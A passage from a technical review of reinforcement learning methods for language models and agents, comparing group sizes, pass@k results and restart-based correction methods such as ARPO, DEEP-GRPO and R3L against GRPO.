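| Further training | Hours | Rollouts | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
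|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts per task | 134 | 10.4 million | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per task | 123 | 14.1 million | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts per task | 174 | 20.0 million | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The gains are small but steady, and larger groups produced them in less time. Sampling many answers to one prompt uses a GPU more efficiently, so the trainer generated about 72 rollouts per second instead of 37. The run with 512 rollouts also used a quarter as many tasks per step and a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

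Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using large groups. Probabilities sum to one, so when an update raises the probability of answers that succeeded, it can lower the probability of correct answers that were not sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 98% of groups of 16 but from only 60% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct choices among 128,000, very large groups stopped correct choices from losing probability. Both the analysis and the simulation treat an answer as a single token, so they don't account for how errors accumulate over a long task.

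The share of rollouts that passed the dynamic-sampling filter rose from 41% to 62%. If every task had the same pass rate, going from 16 to 512 rollouts would have raised that share to almost 100%. Many of the tasks must therefore have been mastered or nearly impossible for this model. On some benchmarks neither run made consistent progress, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. None of their tasks involved an agent acting over many turns.

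### What the untrained model could already solve

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved was about nine percentage points higher for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model than for its trained version. Tests on code and on questions about images led to the same conclusion.

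Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose an untrained model has a pass rate of 0.05 on every problem, and training raises the rate to 0.8 on half of the problems and lowers it to 0.001 on the other half. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

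A model can reach a right answer through a wrong argument, and this is more likely to matter as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The untrained model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They also found that the untrained model already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained one wrote. In their view, current training makes good solutions more likely to be sampled but does not create new ones, while imitating a stronger model can.

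Reinforcement learning can still help on hard tasks. A solution that appears once in 200 attempts is of little practical use, and training can make it routine. The result matters most for solutions that the untrained model wouldn't produce in thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues name interaction with an environment over many turns as one way that training might get past the limit, but they did not test it.

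*Explore More, Drift Less* presents its AppWorld result as a counterexample, because the trained model scored 86.9% on the leaderboard with a single attempt, while the untrained model scored 58.9% with four. But four attempts are too few to settle the question, since the untrained models in the mathematics tests took the lead only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

### Overtraining on solved problems

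Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but interpret the fall differently. If the model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 1/8, and its chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they can still narrow the policy and make the model less likely to solve other problems.

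In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model made 20 training passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To see whether the fall hid any gains, they followed 265 test problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the model solved 70 of them at least once in a new set of 256 attempts. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 test problems that it could solve at the start.

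Some of the 70 gains are probably luck. If a problem's pass rate hasn't changed, a single success across both sets of attempts is as likely to fall in the second set as in the first, and five successes would all fall in the second set only 3% of the time. Only three of the 70 problems had five or more successes. Four of the 265 had at least seven at some point in training, which is hard to explain by chance even though the team checked many problems at six points. Training did make some problems solvable that had seemed unsolvable, but the evidence is strong for only a few.

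Another experiment updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on the harder benchmarks. The trainer gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the group, so these updates could only make the sampled mistakes less likely. GRPO would have made no update on these problems, because it compares rewards within the group and they were all the same.

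However, eight failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. With a pass rate of 0.05, it would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. Some of the gain in this experiment may therefore have come from problems the model could already solve occasionally.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives about 67% of the weight to a problem with no successes in eight attempts, 23% to one with a single success, and none to those with four or more. On the two harder benchmarks, pass@256 ended within 0.2 points of the untrained model's, so the method mainly prevented losses there. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. That benchmark has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. Single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than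 with GRPO on all four benchmarks.

### Learning from other tasks

A policy can improve at a task without ever succeeding at it, because the same weights produce its behaviour on every task. Suppose an AppWorld request takes 20 decisions. Ten of them, such as finding the right function for an app, come up in nearly every request, and the policy gets each one right 60% of the time. It gets each of the other ten right 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the attempt, the pass rate is

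$$0.6^{10}\times0.9^{10}\approx0.002$$

A group of eight would then be mixed less than 2% of the time. If successes on easier requests alone raise the first figure from 60% to 95%, the pass rate on the hard request rises to 0.21 and 85% of its groups are mixed. Once those groups start to contain successes, the policy can also learn the decisions specific to the hard request.

Repeated sampling from a fixed policy can't do this, because the pass rate stays at 0.002 however many rollouts the trainer has tried. The gain also depends on related tasks that the policy can already solve sometimes, and Verma's run of 156 steps without reward had no such tasks.

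The test problems that Chen and colleagues followed provide some evidence for this, since the policy never trained on them. The AppWorld model improved by 46 points on the harder test set, which uses unfamiliar apps, and the software model improved on repositories excluded from its training data. These results show that learning carries over to new tasks, but not that training let the agents solve tasks that direct sampling could not have solved, because the agents attempted each test task only four times. A direct test would take a task with no successes in thousands of rollouts and compare sampling it more with training on neighbouring tasks.

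### Zero-to-one jumps

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was about to solve a mathematics problem it had been failing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight rollouts per problem. A *jump* is a change from no successes on a problem at one check to at least one at the next.

Jumps look abrupt partly because the measurement has only two values. If a pass rate rises smoothly from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts rises from 0.8% to 34%. Jumps can also happen by chance. With 64 attempts at each check, a problem whose pass rate stays at 0.01 would go from no successes at one check to at least one at the next about a quarter of the time.

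Zhu and colleagues found that the policy was more uncertain near the beginning of its failed answers to problems whose success rate later jumped. They converted the entropy at each token into an effective number of options, then divided the average over the first fifth of the answer by the average over the whole answer. A high ratio means the policy was still considering several openings, while a low ratio means it settled on an approach almost at once, which is consistent with a policy repeating the same mistake in every attempt.

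The ratio is a weak predictor. To test whether it could also identify better batches, the team restarted training from one checkpoint with different random samples. The run with higher early uncertainty had 120 jumps, compared with an average of 117.7 for the other. But it also lost 116 previously solved problems, compared with 102.7, so its net gain was smaller. In a test on programming problems with another model, a similar measure ranked a problem that would jump above one that wouldn't 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

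Their method, NAPO (Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization), uses the ratio to learn from all-fail groups. The failure with the highest ratio in the group gets an advantage of −1, the one with the lowest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. NAPO penalizes the most promising failures hardest, on the reasoning that an update can most easily redirect the policy where it still has good alternatives and hardly changes a confident mistake. Mixed groups still use ordinary GRPO.

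The table gives pass@256 before and after training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

NAPO's largest lead over GRPO is three problems out of 30. The untrained model still did best on Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training extends what a model can solve. Grading the failures seems to matter, since NAPO scored 17.5 points higher on AIME 2024 than a version that gave every failure the same small penalty. Results with a Llama model were mixed, and on AIME 2025 NAPO scored 13.3% to GRPO's 20.0%. Zhu and colleagues did not test NAPO on agents.

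### More weight for rare successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how much the policy learns from a success once it has one. Standard training maximizes the average pass rate. The paper instead maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate, as a trainer would by sampling each task until its first success. It shows that the two goals are related through pass@k:

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

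Standard training keeps only the first term. The later terms reward the policy for solving a task at least once in many attempts, and they matter most when p is small.

To avoid the cost of waiting for a success on every task, the method, MaxRL, samples a fixed group and divides each advantage by the group's mean reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R}$$

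The table compares the two methods for groups of eight.

| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, success / failure | MaxRL, success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7.00 / −1.00 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1.00 |

A group with one success has 1.75 times the total weight of an evenly split group, compared with 0.66 times under GRPO.

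When every rollout fails, the mean reward is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so MaxRL makes no update. This also limits how closely it can follow the logarithm. On average, a task's weight is

$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

where T is one less than the group size. The numerator is the chance that T rollouts include a success. At a pass rate of 0.001, the logarithm calls for a weight of 1,000. A group of eight gives about 7, and a group of 512 gives about 400. For standard training, a larger group only makes the estimate less noisy, while for MaxRL it also moves the goal closer to the logarithm.

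*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, MaxRL, did at least as well as GRPO on every task and model tested. On mathematics, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL made sampling at test time up to 20 times as efficient. However, if no attempt at a task succeeds during training, the model learns no more from that task with MaxRL than with GRPO.

### A lower bound on the number of samples

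Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in the worst case, exploration costs at least as much as the untrained model's probabilities imply. They define the *coverage coefficient* as

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π* is the best policy under a given KL penalty and x and y are a task and a response. If the best policy gives a correct response a probability of 0.5 and the untrained model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000. This is roughly how many responses a trainer has to draw from the untrained model before a good one appears by chance.

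With rewards scaled to at most 1, any algorithm that works by sampling needs a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{C,\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

unless it checks at least an eighth of all possible responses. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty and d is the number of adjustable weights. The second term reflects the fact that a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the untrained one. The third is the cost of searching blindly through settings of the weights. In plain terms, if the untrained model almost never produces a good answer, no clever exploration rule can guarantee to find one with few samples.

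The proof applies to a simplified model in which training adjusts only a linear score for each response. It covers algorithms that sample from partly trained policies as well as the original one. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of answers it has to check, which helps when people do the grading. An agent gains less, because it has to complete the rollout before it has an answer to check.

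The worst case in the proof is a single task with one hidden good response, so the model can't learn from other tasks or from partial progress. Real training pools usually offer both, so the bound doesn't contradict the gains on new AppWorld tasks. It does show that no method of sampling whole answers is guaranteed to make up for a weak starting model.

Foster and colleagues also show that less sampling is needed if the trainer can return to a chosen point in an answer and explore from there, and if the model can represent the best policy token by token. The relevant ratio is then the one for a single step. Suppose a task takes 30 decisions and the untrained model gets each one right half the time, while the best policy always does. The ratio is 2 for each decision, compared with 2³⁰, or about a billion, for complete attempts.

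## Restarting partway and correcting failed attempts

Restarting from a chosen point partway through a hard task can save most of the sampling. Suppose a task has two halves, and the policy gets each half right on one try in ten. A complete attempt succeeds once in 100, so the trainer needs about 100 complete attempts for one success. If the trainer can spot a good first half and restart from there, it needs about ten tries at each half. These 20 half-length tries equal ten complete attempts, a tenth of the sampling. With three stages of the same difficulty, restarting would reduce the sampling by a factor of 100.

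To get this saving, the trainer has to recognize the good midpoint, and an outcome reward gives no information about midpoints. The trainer could instead restart once from the middle of every failed attempt, but only about one failed attempt in 11 has a good first half, so only about one restart in 110 succeeds. This loses most of the saving, even though each restart is shorter than a complete attempt.

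The trainer also has to restore the environment. In mathematics this is trivial, because the text so far is the whole state. In a text game like ALFWorld, the trainer can reset the house and replay the agent's commands. On a live website, the trainer can't undo a sent email or a purchase.

### Branching where the agent is uncertain

One way to choose a restart point is to look for where the model is uncertain. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured entropy in agents that search the web or run Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It rose more after search results than after Python output, which is usually a few numbers.

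Their method, ARPO, starts extra rollouts at these points. In their tests, the best split of 16 rollouts was to start eight from the beginning and keep eight for branches. After each tool call, the model writes a few tokens, and the trainer compares their entropy with the entropy at the start of the rollout:

$$P=a+b\,\Delta H$$

Here ΔH is the change in entropy, and a and b are fixed settings. If P exceeds a threshold, the trainer starts several continuations from that point. If the rollouts end before the trainer has used all the branches, it uses the rest for complete rollouts.

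ARPO then treats all 16 rollouts as one GRPO group. The text before a branch belongs to several rollouts, so its effective advantage is the average of their advantages. If one continuation has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, the updates to the shared beginning cancel out, leaving only the updates to the two endings.

The table shows the reported scores averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, where the models could run code, and five sets of questions that require searching.

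| Model | Method | Mathematics | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GRPO | 54.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | DAPO | 54.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | ARPO | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GRPO | 61.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | DAPO | 60.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ARPO | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | GRPO | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | DAPO | 51.0 | 49.8 |
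| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | ARPO | 54.6 | 56.0 |

This is a rare direct comparison of branching with DAPO on agents, and ARPO scored three to six points higher on the search questions. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves harder web research, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 tasks scored 43.7% with ARPO and 36.9% with GRPO. The GAIA test did not include DAPO.

Dong, Mao and colleagues also report that ARPO used about half as many tool calls as GRPO in training, and they credit the selective branching. Branching alone is unlikely to save that much. If eight of 16 rollouts start from the beginning, those eight already make half as many calls as GRPO's 16, so the eight branches would have to make none. The agents trained with ARPO probably also learned to make fewer calls per rollout. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a related method, AEPO, which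 balances entropy during both sampling and policy updates.

ARPO branches at uncertain steps, before the rollout has succeeded or failed. Those steps may be unrelated to the eventual mistake, and if the policy confidently repeats the same mistake, ARPO may not branch where it occurs.

### Resampling from inside failed attempts

Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, restart only from attempts that have already failed. Their method, DEEP-GRPO, samples eight ordinary rollouts, picks one restart point in each failure, and samples eight continuations from it. It picks the point at random, with a probability proportional to

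$$r^2\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wr+b)}}$$

where r is the position in the attempt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The first factor favours late points, which ordinary sampling seldom reaches. The second estimates the chance that a continuation can still succeed, and the trainer fits w and b to the results of earlier restarts.

To check that later points are harder to recover from, one study sampled eight continuations from each of about ten positions per attempt in 636 failed attempts. In a model fitted to the results, the odds of at least one success were about 13 times lower at the end of an attempt than at the start. Position alone predicted recoverability only roughly, ranking a recoverable point above an unrecoverable one 68% of the time.

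DEEP-GRPO compares the eight continuations with one another and trains the model only on the new text. A task can therefore contribute to training even when all eight ordinary rollouts fail. In that case the trainer samples 64 continuations, and if each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all the attempts go wrong in the first line, every later restart point includes the mistake.

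DEEP-GRPO scored 67.7% on grade-school mathematics with a half-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 64.1% with eight rollouts per problem, 65.9% with 16 and 66.2% with 64. If three of eight rollouts fail, DEEP-GRPO samples 32 attempts, 24 of them partial. That is fewer than the 64 rollouts with which GRPO still scored lower, so extra sampling alone doesn't explain DEEP-GRPO's lead. When given many attempts at each problem, DEEP-GRPO also solved more problems at least once.

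| Attempts per problem | Untrained | GRPO | DEEP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 86.8% | 91.2% |
| 128 | 91.4% | 88.4% | 92.9% |

The model trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues described, while the one trained with DEEP-GRPO still did better than the untrained model at 128. Sampling eight continuations from one point worked better than sampling four from each of two points. Training was less efficient when it restarted from both successes and failures than when it restarted only from failures.

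They also trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching for several pieces of evidence. It scored 45.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 39.0 for GRPO and 42.4 for a method that branches at random points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 43.9, compared with 36.3 for GRPO and 43.7 for random branching. Restarting helped on both benchmarks, but choosing the restart points carefully made almost no difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

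### R3L: finding the error and trying again

DEEP-GRPO continues from a failed attempt without any account of what went wrong. Shi and colleagues ask the model to write one. With the usual group of eight, their method, R3L, works as follows:

1. Sample four ordinary rollouts.
2. Have the policy read each one, including any error messages, and write a diagnosis. It classifies the run as a success, an inefficient success or a failure, explains the cause, suggests an improvement, and names the turn where the trouble began.
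3. If the run was not a full success, restore the environment and the conversation to that turn. The policy continues from there with the diagnosis in its prompt.
4. Join the original beginning to the new ending and remove the diagnosis. The agent won't have this advice in use, so the policy has to learn to act well without it.
5. Compare the ordinary and corrected runs as one group, but leave the turns they share out of the update. A correct opening then gets no penalty for a later mistake.
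6. Give successes extra weight.
7. Wherever the second attempt scored higher, also train the policy by imitation to write that diagnosis and to follow it.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a keychain in a dresser. It spent all 25 turns cycling between the same few pieces of furniture and never checked the second armchair, where the keychain was. Following the diagnosis, the agent restarted from the first turn with advice to search systematically, and it succeeded in eight steps. The restart kept none of the original turns, so the benefit came entirely from the advice.

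Step 4 makes the corrected runs off-policy. R3L relies on checked rewards and the extra weight on successes to keep training stable, and it doesn't use an importance ratio to adjust for the off-policy data.

Mathematics problems produce no error messages, so the trainer compares the model's answer with the correct one and describes the type of error without revealing the answer. R3L's mathematics results therefore depend on some outside help that plain GRPO doesn't get.

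### Critique-GRPO and Reflect, Retry, Reward

Critique-GRPO is one of two earlier methods that also give the model a second attempt after written feedback. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method samples all eight rollouts normally, writes a critique of each, and has the model produce eight complete new attempts. It trains on the original eight and the best new one, so it generates 16 complete rollouts and uses nine.

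*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model better at reflecting on its errors. When an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the reward goes only to the reflection's tokens. Writer, the company behind the work, presents the method as a way to improve a model on tasks that lack suitable training data. A model trained this way may still need a second attempt in use, whereas R3L is meant to make the first attempt succeed.

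Shi and colleagues tested an adaptation called Reflect-GRPO, which puts the corrected attempts into an ordinary GRPO group. Reflect-GRPO rewards the whole corrected attempt as well as the reflection, so its scores don't directly measure how well the original method works.

Some correction methods prioritize tasks the model already solves sometimes. *Learning from Failures* (2026) first selects attempts from tasks with medium pass rates and uses other tasks only when it needs more attempts. This may produce more successful corrections, but it gives never-solved tasks low priority.

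### What R3L achieved

The table shows average rewards, which equal success rates on ALFWorld.

| Environment | Model | GRPO | Reflect-GRPO | Critique-GRPO | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.720 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.962 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.521 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.495 |
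| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.614 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.709 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| WebShop | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.569 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.366 | 0.347 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.378 | 0.356 | 0.388 | 0.403 |
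| ScienceWorld | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.374 | 0.398 |
| ScienceWorld | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.123 |

R3L beat GRPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its gain of 21 points on ALFWorld with the smallest model was by far the largest, and the other gains ranged from about 1.5 to 5 points. The ALFWorld test set has 140 tasks, so the 1.5-point gain with the 7-billion-parameter model amounts to about two tasks. On ScienceWorld, the environment where successes are rarest, R3L gained only two to five points.

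Shi and colleagues name DAPO and RAFT as the main examples of compute-intensive oversampling. Of the two, they tested only RAFT, which R3L beat in every agent comparison. DAPO appears in their results only as the source of mathematics problems, so their experiments can't show whether R3L is better than DAPO's dynamic sampling, either in accuracy or for the same compute.

With the smallest model, R3L scored 0.721 on grade-school mathematics problems and GRPO scored 0.474, a relative gain of 52%. But the untrained model scored 0.665 in the same answer format. Training on competition problems with GRPO had lowered its score, and most of R3L's lead comes from avoiding that loss. When both methods trained on grade-school problems, R3L scored 0.867 and GRPO 0.814.

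#### Group sizes and conflicting scores

A second experiment varied the group size with the smallest model.

| Group size | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GRPO | 0.742 | 0.588 | 0.332 |
| 4 | R3L | 0.886 | 0.624 | 0.438 |
| 8 | GRPO | 0.780 | 0.620 | 0.366 |
| 8 | R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.482 |
| 16 | GRPO | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.372 |
| 16 | R3L | 0.932 | 0.668 | 0.486 |

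On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, R3L with groups of four rollouts beat GRPO with groups of 16. Increasing the group size from eight to 16 hardly helped either method, which suggests that the extra rollouts were mostly similar to the first eight.

Several scores in the rows for groups of eight differ from the main results, although the model, tasks and group size are the same. GRPO's ALFWorld score rises from 0.720 in the main results to 0.780 here, and R3L's ScienceWorld score rises from 0.385 to 0.482. Critique-GRPO's ALFWorld score drops from 0.914 to 0.854, so R3L's lead over it grows from 1.4 points to 7.4. The paper does not explain the differences. R3L comes first in both sets of results, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

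#### Removing one part at a time

Shi and colleagues also retrained the smallest model without individual parts of R3L.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| No extra weight on successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.373 |
| Shared beginning included in the update | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.378 |
| No diagnosis or restart | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 |
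| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |

Without any diagnoses or restarts, the method beat GRPO by 17 points on ALFWorld. By this measure, restarting accounts for only about three of the 21 points gained on ALFWorld, but for most of the gain on WebShop.

Another comparison suggests that restarting matters more. GRPO with eight ordinary rollouts and extra weight on successes scored 0.807 on ALFWorld, so Shi and colleagues attribute about 60% of the gain there to the restarts and the masking of the shared beginning. But R3L without restarts, which also uses ordinary rollouts and extra weight on successes, scored 0.894. The two methods differ in other settings, such as the KL penalty, which R3L omits. Either these settings matter nearly as much as the restarts, or scores vary by several points from run to run.

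With the total number of rollouts fixed at eight, the ALFWorld score fell as the number of successive retries increased. It was 0.928 with one retry per ordinary rollout, 0.913 with two, and 0.896 with four. Retrying the same run more often leaves fewer rollouts for different starting attempts.

### How often the diagnosis is right

Averaged over training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's second attempts beat the first 65% of the time on ALFWorld, 24% on WebShop and 14% on ScienceWorld. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 74%, 37% and 20%. The Llama model's rate on ALFWorld was only 13%, consistent with its poor results there. Some of these improvements are due to chance, since a second attempt without any advice would also sometimes succeed where the first had failed.

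Shi and colleagues then checked whether the model had correctly identified the turn where the error occurred. For ScienceWorld, they located the error from the environment's subgoal scores. For the other two environments, people and another language model labelled 100 failed runs each. The table shows results at training step 400. A diagnosis counts as correct if it was within one turn of the label.

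| Environment and model | Correct turn | Retry success, correct turn | Retry success, wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 63% | 81% | 37% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 76% | 85% | 43% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| ScienceWorld, 1.5 billion | 61% | 76% | 29% |

They conclude that finding the right turn causes more retries to succeed. That is plausible, but simple mistakes are probably easier to locate and to fix, so the type of failure may explain part of the difference.

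The ScienceWorld figures are also hard to reconcile. The last row implies that about 58% of retries succeeded at step 400, and the corresponding figures for step 100 imply 34%, yet on average only 14% of second attempts beat the first. The two measurements must have covered different sets of runs or counted success differently.

Diagnoses were less accurate early in training. At step 100, the smaller model identified the correct turn 43% of the time on ALFWorld and 36% on ScienceWorld. Its retries brought little improvement until after a warm-up period, and on ALFWorld its reward rose quickly only after step 120. This is a drawback on hard tasks, where corrections are most needed at the start.

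Restarts also saved less work early in training. As training went on, the average restart point moved from about turn 2 to beyond turn 6 on ALFWorld, and from about turn 2 to beyond turn 12 on ScienceWorld. Restarting at turn 2 of a 25-turn run repeats nearly all of it. The agent gets the large saving in the two-halves example only once it can already handle the first part of the task.

### The extra weight on successes

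R3L gives successes extra weight to stop failures from dominating the update. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum for the multiplier α:

$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)\,|\bar A^-|}{p\,\bar A^+}$$

where p is the share of rollouts with a positive advantage, and the two averages are over the negative and positive advantages. They state that this minimum ranges from about 1.2 to 3.0 in practice and set α to 3. But advantages within a group sum to zero, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the formula always gives exactly 1. The stated range comes from assuming that the average failure has at least as large an advantage as the average success, which can't be true when failures are in the majority.

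The paper also gives two different rules for applying the weight. In the main text, every rollout with the highest reward in its group gets an advantage of 3. In an appendix, such a rollout gets an advantage of 1, but only if its reward is at least 1. The table shows what each rule does when rewards are 0 or 1.

| Successes out of 8 | GRPO, success / failure | Main text, success / failure | Appendix, success / failure |
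|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / +3.00 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +3.00 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +3.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +3.00 / −2.65 | +1.00 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | +3.00 / – | +1.00 / – |

The two rules differ most when all eight attempts in a group fail. The main rule, read literally, reinforces all eight at full strength because they tie for the highest reward. The appendix rule gives them zero, which is far more sensible. The paper leaves unclear which rule produced its results.

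Neither rule increases the advantage of a lone success by much. The main rule raises it from 2.65 to 3, and the appendix rule lowers it to 1. Both rules give the largest boost to successes on easy tasks and keep reinforcing tasks that the policy always solves.

If the experiments used the appendix rule, α had no effect on tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, since every success got exactly 1. The ALFWorld scores for five values of α ranged from 0.914 to 0.942, and the grade-school mathematics scores from 0.671 to 0.732. Under that rule, these differences would come from chance alone.

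### What correction costs

The table gives costs per training step with groups of eight. Turns and training tokens appear to be totals for a group.

| Task and model | Cost | GRPO | Reflect-GRPO | Critique-GRPO | R3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | Turns | 114 | 147 | 208 | 75 |
| | Training tokens | 44,100 | 52,400 | 36,200 | 22,300 |
| | Sampling | 406 s | 493 s | 756 s | 372 s |
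| | Updating | 88 s | 109 s | 94 s | 104 s |
| ALFWorld, 4 billion | Turns | 82 | 108 | 154 | 59 |
| | Training tokens | 70,200 | 83,900 | 50,600 | 26,900 |
| | Sampling | 714 s | 836 s | 1,357 s | 670 s |
| | Updating | 189 s | 219 s | 197 s | 209 s |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Turns | 8.7 | 16.6 | 25.1 | 11.2 |
| | Training tokens | 28,700 | 42,200 | 30,900 | 25,500 |
| | Sampling | 1,148 s | 1,393 s | 2,318 s | 774 s |
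| | Updating | 121 s | 147 s | 130 s | 226 s |

On ALFWorld, R3L used about a third fewer turns than GRPO with the smaller model. But sampling was only 8% faster and updates were slower, so the two stages together took 4% less time. Each diagnosis takes roughly 500 tokens to write, which uses up some of the saving. Critique-GRPO took nearly 80% longer per step than R3L, so R3L is the better choice even if their accuracy is about the same.

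Part of R3L's speed comes from omitting the KL penalty rather than from restarting, because without the penalty it doesn't need to run the frozen reference model. In mathematics, R3L took more turns than GRPO but a third less sampling time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the missing reference model. DAPO removes the KL penalty from GRPO too, so a fair test of restarting would compare R3L and GRPO without it.

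The paper's rollout counts are also inconsistent. Four ordinary rollouts and at most four retries make a maximum of eight, the same as GRPO, but one table lists a total of eight to 16, depending on how many runs need a retry. If the table is right, R3L can sample up to twice as many rollouts as GRPO on hard tasks, although the retries are shorter.

### Tasks with no successes in 32 attempts

R3L's results are averages over tasks of all difficulties, so they don't show how often it succeeds on tasks the policy has never solved. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) selected such tasks by sampling 32 answers to each of about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and keeping only the problems where every answer was wrong. This left 6,580 problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3,642 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

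LatentRevise changes a failed answer directly instead of asking the model to criticize it. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. LatentRevise keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts the embeddings of the first 80% of the failed answer. It searches for changes that make the correct final answer more likely and the failed ending less likely, while keeping the text close to ordinary language.

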